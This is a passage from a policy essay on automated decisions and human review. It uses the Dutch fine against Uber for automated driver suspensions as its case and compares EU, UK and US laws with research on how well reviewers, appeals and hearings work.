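The largest penalty so far under Article 22 began with a complaint in France. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and added to the complaint in 2021. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the drivers objected to the information they received, to transfers of their data outside the EU, and to automated decisions that disconnected them from the platform. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's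 European headquarters is in Amsterdam, and it worked with the CNIL.

The complaint led to three fines. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that this would be the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after one of €1.2 billion against Meta.

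The third decision covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. The EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, summarizes it in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Fraud could mean taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

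Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those drivers without human review. It also denies automating any permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), Uber said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers can appeal.

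The point about brief suspensions is probably the most interesting legally, because Article 22 covers only decisions with serious effects. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that a temporary automated block was not serious enough. The authority answers that a blocked driver immediately loses all income from Uber. That is a strong answer for someone who pays for a car out of each week's fares, though it may be weaker if the block lasts an hour. Whether Uber automated permanent deactivations is a question of fact that its internal records should settle.

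Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because its practice affected few drivers, and says that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total, which makes the objection harder to assess. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. The authority accepts that Uber has since changed its practice. That may be a reason for a smaller fine, but it does not make the earlier decisions lawful.

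Uber points to its appeals, but the authority wanted a person to look at the case before the driver lost the account. A later appeal is enough only if one of the three exceptions allowed the software to decide alone. The published summaries deal with fraud and ratings, so they do not settle the case of a driver who may be drunk. In that case, a company could argue that it had to act before anyone was free to read the complaint.

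Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The outcome is hard to predict. According to PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines is either under challenge or already annulled. The drivers receive none of the fine, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. In another Dutch case, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. If the court accepts this, the Article would cover decisions that software makes about a driver many times a day, as well as rare events such as suspensions.

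### Has the digital omnibus changed Article 22?

Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. One amendment would have turned Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

The most important change would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, according to the Commission's explanation, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). If several automated methods worked equally well, the company should choose the less intrusive one. The change would have made it far easier for a platform to suspend drivers by software. Drivers would have kept their right to contest a suspension, but only after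 losing their accounts.

The Commission wanted more legal certainty, and companies have reason to complain that "necessary" is vague. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal gave up a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have had doubts as well. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, that appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22.

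The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) describes the Council's changes to the GDPR and mentions none to Article 22. The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position before they can negotiate, so the proposal could return. Other laws depend on the result. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, warns that weaker GDPR rights could leave workers with less evidence when they use the EU's Platform Work Directive, which has its own rules on human review.

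### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, whether or not they make decisions alone. Most of its duties concern systems it lists as "high-risk", including software used to end work relationships or monitor workers' behaviour. The list also mentions access to self-employment, so a system that suspends ride-hailing drivers would probably count as high-risk.

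An organisation that uses such a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The developer must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. These duties apply even when an analyst makes the final decision and Article 22 no longer helps. But they do not require the overseer to contact the driver.

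The Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. More generally, organisations must inform people when such a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. This duty is wider than the GDPR's notice requirement because it includes decisions that a person makes with the software's help. Whether a platform counts as an "employer" may depend on the driver's legal status, but the general duty applies regardless of that status.

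A person seriously harmed by a decision can then request an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The driver could learn that software had classed the complaint as a safety matter and that an analyst had relied on that classification. The Act gives the driver no right to reply to the explanation or to have a person reconsider the case. Anyone who wants to be heard has to rely on the GDPR, employment law or the platform's own appeals.

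Some organisations must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. They have to identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, and what they will do if those risks occur, including how they will handle complaints. This is one of the few places where the law requires anyone to consider affected third parties. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A ride-hailing company would not normally have this duty. The Act encourages but does not require these organisations to involve representatives of affected groups in the assessment.

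Anyone who believes that an organisation has broken the Act, including the passenger, the driver's family and other drivers, can complain to a supervisory authority. Such a complaint is about whether the company uses the system lawfully, and the authority does not have to reopen the driver's case.

Most of this does not apply yet. The AI part of the omnibus, adopted on 29 June 2026, became law and postponed the high-risk duties. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes work, and 2 August 2028 for the other high-risk group, mainly AI in products that already need safety approval. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect before 2 December 2027.

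### Britain, Colorado and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then loosened it. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general prohibition with permission subject to safeguards, but keeps stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. A company can now rely on its "legitimate interests", which can include preventing fraud, where EU law would require a contract, a legal authorisation or consent.

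In return, the company must tell people about significant decisions that software has made about them. It must also let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", which makes the warning against token reviewers part of the law. A British driver therefore has a weaker claim than a French one to have a person consider the case before the decision is made, but much the same claim to be heard afterwards. Mills & Reeve caution that the process for which the Dutch authority fined Uber might still have been illegal in Britain.

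Colorado's SB 26-189, due to apply from January 2027, replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It covers technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, so it reaches some decisions in which a person takes part. Organisations must tell people that they are using such technology. After an adverse outcome, they have 30 days to give the person affected a plain description of the decision and the technology's role. That person can ask the organisation to correct factual errors in their data and to have a human reconsider the decision, but the organisation must provide this review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

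Under that condition, a platform that suspends thousands of people might argue that review is unreasonable, but a lender that refuses a few hundred loans a year could hardly do so. It is unclear how much review people will get, because Colorado's rules detailing the law are still proposals and a court order limits its enforcement for now. Ride-hailing drivers in Colorado depend less on the outcome because a separate 2024 state law covers their deactivations, and Uber's Colorado policy reflects that law.

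California regulates automated decisions through its privacy rules, and businesses must comply with the rules on these decisions from January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions are close to those European regulators set for a genuine reviewer. The California rules also name independent contractors and suspensions, so they fit the driver's case unusually well.

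A business must give notice before it uses the technology and must offer a way to opt out. In most cases it can instead let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, provided they can submit information for the reviewer to consider. A driver who opts out can insist in advance that software will not decide alone, but isn't guaranteed a hearing when a person decides. An appeal lets the driver tell the reviewer about the beer, though only after the suspension. People can also ask how the technology reached its decision, and the business has 45 days to answer, which it can extend.

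From July 2027, California's SB 947 bars employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss a worker. A person must first look for independent support for the software's conclusion. This involves a person before the worker loses the job, as the Dutch authority wanted Uber to do. But that person can look for support in sensor data and customer complaints without asking the worker what happened, so the duty to investigate is weaker than a duty to hear the worker.

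### A law that hears both sides

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services that carry other people's content. It is a useful contrast to the driver's case because both start with one person reporting another and a company having to respond.

Suppose a restaurant owner reports a review on a website as defamatory. The website must confirm that it received the report and tell the owner what it decides. If it removes the review, it must give the author a statement of reasons that includes the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. It may name the person who reported the review only where strictly necessary.

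Both sides can then complain through the website's internal system. The author can argue that the review was lawful, and if the website leaves the review up, the owner can argue that it should have come down. They have at least six months to complain, and it is free. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the website may not leave them to software alone. People can also complain when a platform suspends their account over what they posted. Small companies don't have to offer this complaint system.

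Either side can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform must engage with it in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

Some people may abuse the rights given to those who report others, and the Act includes a safeguard against this. After a warning, platforms must suspend the handling of reports and complaints from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones, and must also suspend service to people who frequently post plainly illegal content. Uber says it already looks for false complaints, so a similar rule would not be new to the industry.

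Under the Act, the restaurant owner and the review's author see each other's arguments only if the website passes them on. Other people with an interest, such as readers who found the review useful, have no right to complain about its removal. The ride-hailing driver probably cannot use the Act, because it covers online intermediaries and the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service.

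### Do most laws protect only the decision subject?

The table sets out what each law requires in an individual case. "The organisation" means whoever made the decision.

| Law | Who is told | When | What they may submit | Who reviews | Deadline | Rights of third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and notice rules | Decision subject | When the organisation collects data, and on request | Views and objections, if software decided alone under a contract or consent | A person acting for the organisation | One month to answer a request, or three in complex cases | None in the review |
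| EU AI Act (work systems from December 2027) | Decision subject; also workers and their representatives | Before use at work; explanation on request | Nothing on the individual case | No right to a review | None for the explanation | Complaint to an authority about a breach |
| UK 2025 Act | Decision subject | No fixed time | Representations and objections | A person acting for the organisation | None in the safeguards themselves | None in the review |
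| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decision subject | When the technology is in use, and after an adverse outcome | Corrections and a request to reconsider | A person, where commercially reasonable | 30 days for the notice of an adverse outcome | None in the review |
| California privacy rules | Decision subject | Before use, and on request | Information for an appeal, if the business offers one | A person who can overturn the decision | 45 days to answer an information request, extendable | None in the review |
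| Digital Services Act | The person who posted and the person who reported | After the decision | A complaint from either side | Supervised by qualified staff, then an outside body if asked | 90 days for the outside body, or 180 in very complex cases | The person who reported can contest the outcome |

SB 947 is missing because its main rule tells the employer to investigate and does not set up an exchange with the worker.

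The claim that most laws protect only the decision subject is largely right about hearings. Only the Digital Services Act lets anyone other than the decision subject contest the outcome of a particular case. The decision subject also has less protection than the claim suggests. The AI Act requires that people be informed but not that they be heard, and California lets a business offer an opt-out instead of an appeal.

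The claim is less accurate about information and enforcement. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives, and it lets anyone report a breach. Third parties also have some protection without taking part in the review. The passenger has a GDPR right to see the data the company holds about them, and their privacy can limit what the company tells the driver. But neither protection lets the passenger challenge the outcome.

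The gap exists partly because most of these laws grew out of data protection, which gives people rights over information about themselves, and the suspension is mainly a decision about the driver. Lawmakers may also have wanted to spare companies the work of finding everyone with an interest in the decision. Under the Digital Services Act, that work is small because the person who reported the content has already identified themselves to the platform or at least used its reporting form. The same is true of the passenger, so the difficulty of finding people does not explain why the passenger has no say.

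The kind of evidence may be a better explanation. The restaurant owner and the author are arguing about a text they can both read, while the driver and the passenger are arguing about an evening trip that may have left no record. A detailed account of the complaint could also let the driver identify the passenger.

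## Does hearing the affected person make the review more accurate?

The law often lets a company review a suspension without asking the driver anything. If an analyst can work out what happened from the complaint, the sensor data and the software's score, hearing the driver adds little except delay. It therefore makes sense to look first at how well staff do on their own.

### Reviewers on their own

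Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people do this oversight badly. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement on a single case, so his argument is about human review.

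Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone. Green objects that these restrictions miss most of the controversial cases, because an official already signs off on them, and that an agency can avoid the restrictions by adding a token reviewer. Fourteen documents stress that staff remain free to disagree with the software, but Green argues that people are bad at judging when to disagree. London police officers who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

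The other seven documents ask for "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that reviewers should understand the software and weigh all the relevant information. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces over-reliance on software but does not remove it. He also sees a contradiction in agencies buying software because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to spot its mistakes.

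Green argues that an ineffective safeguard can still do harm, because it makes faulty software look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a bad investigation, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require an agency to justify the software in writing before using it, and to show evidence that people can do the checking it plans to give them. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, approves surveillance technology. Affected people would have a say in whether an agency uses the software, but no part in individual cases.

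The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. In an evaluation he mentions, staff overrode many of the errors made by the child protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that some judges make better decisions than the algorithm recommends. When researchers gave a model additional information, it predicted those judges' decisions better and the weaker judges' decisions worse. A likely reason is that the better judges used facts the algorithm did not have.

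Newer experiments also suggest that reviewers don't always simply obey the system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe one in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return or keep money that someone had lent them. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose from pairs of these people whom to hire or lend to, and paid them more if they chose well. Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "generic" system that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, or from a "fair" system that ignored both.

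The team warned the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as much as others followed the fair one. Without advice, the professionals had favoured women. The fair system removed that preference, while the generic system turned it into a preference for men and also worked against Italian applicants. But the professionals did not follow either system very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking the advice. They departed from it partly because of their own preferences, such as Germans preferring Germans.

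In later interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They also thought they were better than software at judging an applicant's particular situation. They had little chance to do so in the experiment, because they saw only six characteristics on a screen and could not ask the applicant anything. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in a summary that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That seems reasonable, although choosing people for a five-minute arithmetic test is very different from hiring them.

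People followed biased advice much more closely in another experiment, which *BiasLab* (2026) cites. Participants chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time, though they chose evenly between groups without AI. How much people follow software evidently depends on the task and on how the advice is presented, so a company cannot assume that its reviewers will have the same error rate as the participants in someone else's experiment.

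The effort needed to correct an AI also affects how often people do it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had extracted from company reports. They corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra work. An analyst who can confirm a suspension with one click but must write a paragraph to lift it has a similar incentive to confirm it. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake were more likely to override wrong advice, but the money did not restore their willingness to admit that they did not know the answer. This is a serious problem in a review, because a reviewer who is unsure may do best to stop and ask the driver.

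### Facts that are not in the file

A company that doesn't want to rely on one reviewer can add more. Suppose three reviewers each decide correctly 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. All three will be right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two will be right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). A majority vote is therefore correct 78.4% of the time, or 83.7% with five such reviewers.

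The gain comes entirely from the independence of the reviewers' mistakes. If the same faulty file misleads all three in the same way, they are all right or all wrong, and the majority is correct 70% of the time, just like one reviewer. Real cases probably lie in between. If, for example, the file misleads everyone in 20% of cases and each reviewer is independently right 87.5% of the time in the rest, one reviewer is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right about 76.6% of the time. Adding more reviewers cannot raise this above 80%, because none of them can see what the file leaves out.

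The driver may be able to say what is missing from the file. Suppose the company suspends 1,000 drivers and 200 of the suspensions are wrong. In 120 of those, the outcome depends on a fact that is not in the file and that only the driver can point out, such as the earlier passenger's beer. The company could ask that passenger about it, but would have no reason to until the driver mentioned it.

Staff who read only the files can correct at most 80 of the mistakes. If one reader finds half of them, 40 drivers get their accounts back. A second reader who works independently and finds half of the rest adds 20 more. If the company instead asks every driver for an explanation, and half of the 120 send one that convinces the reviewer, it restores 60 more accounts. In this example, hearing drivers corrects three times as many wrongful suspensions as hiring the second reader.

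But the 800 drivers who did break the rules will also send explanations. If a tenth of them succeed, the hearings add 80 wrongly restored accounts and only 60 correctly restored ones, making the company's decisions less accurate overall. The two effects cancel out when 7.5% of the guilty drivers succeed. If a wrongful suspension counts four times as heavily as a wrongful clearance, as it did in one of the earlier calculations, hearing drivers remains worthwhile until 30% of the guilty drivers succeed. Much therefore depends on whether the reviewer can check what the driver says, and time-stamped dashcam video is easier to check than an explanation about beer.

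Green doubts that a right to human intervention improves decisions, because the reviewer still has to judge the software's output and people do that badly. His evidence is stronger against appeals in which nobody sends anything new. In an experiment like the Joint Research Centre's, the reviewer and the software have the same facts about each applicant. An analyst who receives a video from the driver has information the software never had, and needs much less skill to see that the score was wrong.

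Courts make mistakes when they decide without hearing one side. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection lawsuits. When they don't respond, the creditor can request a default judgment, and court attorneys check the papers, which run to about 55 pages per case, in an average of four minutes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment and trained law students later re-examined it. The students found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. In 10%, the creditor should have received less money, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. Court staff and judges had handled these cases, so the mistakes were human.

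Better tools can reduce such errors. The team built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and points to the relevant passage. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. But the audit counted only mistakes that a careful reader could find in the creditor's papers. If the defendant has already paid, or shares a name with the person who owes the money, the papers may look perfect. The true error rate could therefore be higher, and the defendant may be the only one who can point out the missed errors.

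Staff can sometimes find missing information without hearing from the affected person. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studied sellers' appeals on a large shopping platform, where a second reviewer re-examines appeals that a first reviewer has rejected. The second reviewer often reverses the rejection because of an extra check, such as whether an invoice is authentic, rather than better reasoning about the same documents. A language model predicting the second reviewer's decision agreed with it in 70.8% of cases. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the system also tracked which checks the reviewers had made and could request more information, and to 95.8% when it could also draw on similar past cases.

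Two of the three authors work for Amazon, and agreement with the second reviewer does not prove that reviewer right. Still, it is useful that the system can ask for things such as the seller's original purchase invoice. A ride-hailing company's software could similarly ask, before an analyst opens the file, whether anyone had spilled a drink in the car that day.

### How often reviews change the decision

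Affected people are heard mainly through appeals, so appeal success rates are one possible source of evidence. Some of the highest are in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of American public health insurance for older people. According to the health policy organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers changed 80.7% of the decisions they reconsidered, so about 9% of all refusals were changed.

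People made these decisions, at least formally. Before an insurer issues a refusal on medical grounds, a doctor or another suitable health professional must review it. Insurers also use software in this work, but the published figures do not separate out the refusals that involved software.

The outside bodies that hear disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This figure combines moderation decisions made by software and by staff, and it leaves out the far larger number of people who never took a dispute to these bodies.

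British disability benefits allow a closer comparison between a review on paper and a hearing. A civil servant decides a claim for Personal Independence Payment, usually after a health professional has assessed the claimant. A claimant who disagrees must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider. Another official then reviews the decision, mainly from the file. A claimant who is still dissatisfied can appeal to an independent tribunal. In 2018–19, about a fifth of the department's reviews changed the award, while nearly three-quarters of the appeals decided at a tribunal hearing succeeded. The success rate for appeals has been somewhat lower in recent years.

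| Review | Who made the original decision | Decisions counted | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Insurers' staff, sometimes with software | The 11.5% of refusals that patients or doctors appealed | 80.7% |
| EU outside bodies, first half of 2025 | Platforms' software and staff | Closed cases among more than 1,800 disputes | 52% |
| UK disability benefit, official's review, 2018–19 | Civil servants | Reviews that claimants requested | About a fifth |
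| UK disability benefit, tribunal, 2018–19 | Civil servants | Appeals decided at a hearing | Nearly three-quarters |

None of these figures covers only automated decisions. The British figures, which allow the best comparison between cases reviewed on paper and cases reviewed at a hearing, concern decisions that people made.

### Does the hearing cause the change?

Hearing the claimant may explain part of the difference between the two British figures, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. They tend to have strong cases, good advice or a lot of determination. The Medicare figures show how much this matters. If all the refusals that patients did not appeal were correct, about 9% of all refusals would have been wrong. If those refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure would be about 81%. We can't tell from the overturn rate alone which is closer to the truth.

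The reviewers also differ. The official who reconsiders a disability claim works for the department that refused it. The tribunal is independent, and its panel for this benefit includes a doctor and a member with experience of disability, so it might reverse more decisions even if it never met a claimant.

New documents are another possible cause. A claimant may have obtained a specialist's letter by the time of the hearing, or a patient's doctor may send the insurer a test result missing from the first request. The letter would probably have had the same effect if the claimant had mailed it. Supplying the letter still counts as participation, but it's a reason to let people send evidence, not necessarily to meet them.

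Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies for online disputes, overturned platforms' decisions in over three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings. Some of these reversals were default rulings for the user because the platform had not supplied the content in question. Such cases raise the overturn rate without showing that the original decision was wrong or that the user said anything persuasive.

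Two pieces of British evidence suggest that claimants' own accounts matter. When tribunal judges had to record why they had overturned disability decisions, the reason they gave most often was convincing oral evidence from the claimant. In 2019 the department began spending more time contacting claimants for missing evidence before deciding reconsiderations, and it then changed more awards at that stage. But the judges may not know exactly what changed their minds, and the officials had more time as well as more contact with claimants. The increase in changed awards also doesn't necessarily mean that more awards were correct.

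A randomised trial could separate these explanations. A ride-hailing company would take a sample of all its suspensions, including those that nobody had appealed, and assign each case by lot to one of four kinds of review:

- one analyst reads the file;
- two analysts read the same file independently;
- one analyst reads the file and the driver's written answers and documents;
- one analyst reads all of that and also speaks to the driver.

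The company would also assign analysts by lot, from a single pool. Comparing the first two groups would show what a second reader adds. The third group would show the effect of new facts and documents, and the fourth would show whether a conversation adds anything further. The company would have to count every driver in their assigned group, including those who never replied, because leaving those drivers out would again limit the results to motivated people.

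The trial also needs a way to know which answers were correct, or it would measure only how often analysts change their minds. The company could use cases with decisive evidence, such as a clear camera recording, and hide that evidence until the analysts had answered. It would have to count both wrongful suspensions and wrongful clearances. Detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 85% would take about 900 cases in each group by the usual statistical standards, which a large platform could manage. Nobody would have to lose an account for the experiment if the company revealed the hidden evidence before making the final decision and left the normal appeal open.

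A cheaper version would have each analyst record a verdict based on the file, then read the driver's reply and decide again. This would show directly what the reply changed, but analysts may be reluctant to reverse a verdict they have just recorded. Researchers do not appear to have run either version on automated suspensions.

### The Michigan fraud accusations

A right to reply does not make a review more accurate if people don't know they need to reply. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which checked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with employers' reports. It sometimes spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been paid while unemployed.

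When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Claimants had ten days to answer. The agency posted many of these questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and sent later letters to old addresses. If a claimant didn't answer, the software treated the silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. Claimants then had to repay the benefits with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state took money from wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only then, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

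The agency stopped making these decisions by software alone in 2015. It later re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without staff and concluded that 93% were wrong. It also reversed many findings that staff had helped make, though a smaller share. In 2022 Michigan's highest court allowed claimants to seek damages for the violation of their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

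The 93% is a much better measure of how often the system was wrong than the appeal figures are, because it comes from a re-examination of a whole group of decisions, not just the ones people were determined enough to contest. It doesn't show that a hearing would have corrected all the errors, or that only a hearing could have. A competent official could have seen from the file that the software had spread someone's earnings over the wrong weeks. It is harder to tell from a file whether a claimant lied or made an honest mistake, and a finding of fraud depends on that distinction.

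*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares welfare systems partly by who is harmed by a false positive. In Michigan it was the claimants, so the agency had little immediate reason to find out why so many of them had failed to answer. A ride-hailing company has the same problem with unanswered questions if it posts them in the app just after locking the driver out.

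### Can the driver see the evidence?

Even a driver who receives the notice and replies in time may not know what to argue against. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, divides failed challenges to algorithmic decisions into five types, which apply to the driver as follows:

- Opacity: the driver does not learn why the company closed the account.
- Explanation without evidence: the company says that it suspects impairment, but the driver cannot check the complaint or the sensor data.
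- Evidence without a forum: the driver has a video that contradicts the complaint and nowhere to send it.
- A forum without standards: the company accepts the video but has no clear rule about what would make an appeal succeed.
- Standards without a remedy: the company admits the mistake and leaves the account closed.

Stewart argues that researchers and lawmakers have focused on opacity, although an explanation is of limited use to people who cannot test whether it is true. To see whether challengers with access to evidence succeed more often, he collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 from court databases, published enforcement actions, academic surveys and journalism. The cases concerned matters including jobs, housing, credit and public benefits. Among the 120 cases with an outcome to count, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 in which they had full or partial access to evidence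 about the system, and in one of the 11 in which they had none.

The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with access to evidence won between 92% and 94% of their cases, whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no access, and all four lost. But in six cases against online platforms, challengers could examine the algorithm fully and still lost because, according to Stewart, an American law known as Section 230 shielded the platforms from liability.

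Stewart says the gap between 101 of 109 and one of 11 almost certainly reflects which cases reach a court. Lawyers turn down clients whose claims they cannot prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in a case that already looks strong. A company that knows its records are damaging may settle before a judgment, and Stewart counted settlements of at least $50,000 as successes. The sample's overall success rate is also unusually high, at 102 wins in 120 cases, probably in part because regulators publish the enforcement actions they win.

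In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system. This made well-argued cases more likely to count as having access, and such cases win more often anyway. He also did all the coding alone. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he reached the same answer on access in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that someone else would agree with him. One of his tables lists 120 finished cases and another lists 121. These problems are unlikely to erase so large a gap, but the 9% success rate for cases without access is a rough figure because it comes from only 11 finished cases.

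As a remedy, he proposes a right to test the software. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the person could ask for access to the version that made it. They could then make up to 50 attempts at changing some of the input to see whether the result changes. A large change in the result would be grounds for an appeal, which the organisation could answer by showing that there was a good reason for the software to treat the two inputs differently. Where people might use such tests to learn how to evade fraud checks, a licensed representative would carry them out.

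The driver or a representative could use such a test to check whether the word "alcohol" alone had led to the suspension. The result might also help other drivers, but the reviewer would still need the driver's account, and ideally the dashcam video, to find out where the smell came from.

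## Do people accept decisions more readily when they can take part?

A hearing might be worth holding even if it never changed a suspension, if drivers who had spoken accepted the result more readily. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s under the name procedural justice, the fairness of the procedure behind a decision as distinct from the decision itself. They have repeatedly found that people rate a procedure as fairer when they can state their views, which is known as the "voice effect".

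### Speaking too late to change anything

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, set out two explanations for why people value a chance to speak. The first, which goes back to Thibaut and Walker (1975), is that speaking gives them some control over the result. The second is that people see a hearing as a sign that the authority respects them and takes them seriously, which they value whatever the result. If the first explanation were complete, people would not value a chance to speak after the decision was final.

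In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), an experimenter set students a goal for a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, too late to change the goal, still rated it fairer than those who had not spoken. Giving students relevant information about the task also raised their ratings, but giving them irrelevant information did not.

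The students who spoke too late also felt more in control than the silent ones, so some may have hoped that the experimenter would relent. But the feeling of control explained only part of the voice effect. The stakes were also low, since the goal applied to a short task and nobody lost any income. A driver who learns that their account will stay closed whatever they say may be much less grateful for the chance to speak.

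Later research supports both explanations. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000), which reports two laboratory studies, adds that people's wish to speak depends on the authority they are complaining to. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result for software. In a 2018 experiment, people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecast much.

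### Do appeals make automated decisions seem fairer?

Two experiments on automated decisions gave different answers. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment about content moderation, where a social media platform takes down posts or closes accounts. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and asked people how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision seemed and how much control they felt. No form of appeal improved any of these ratings.

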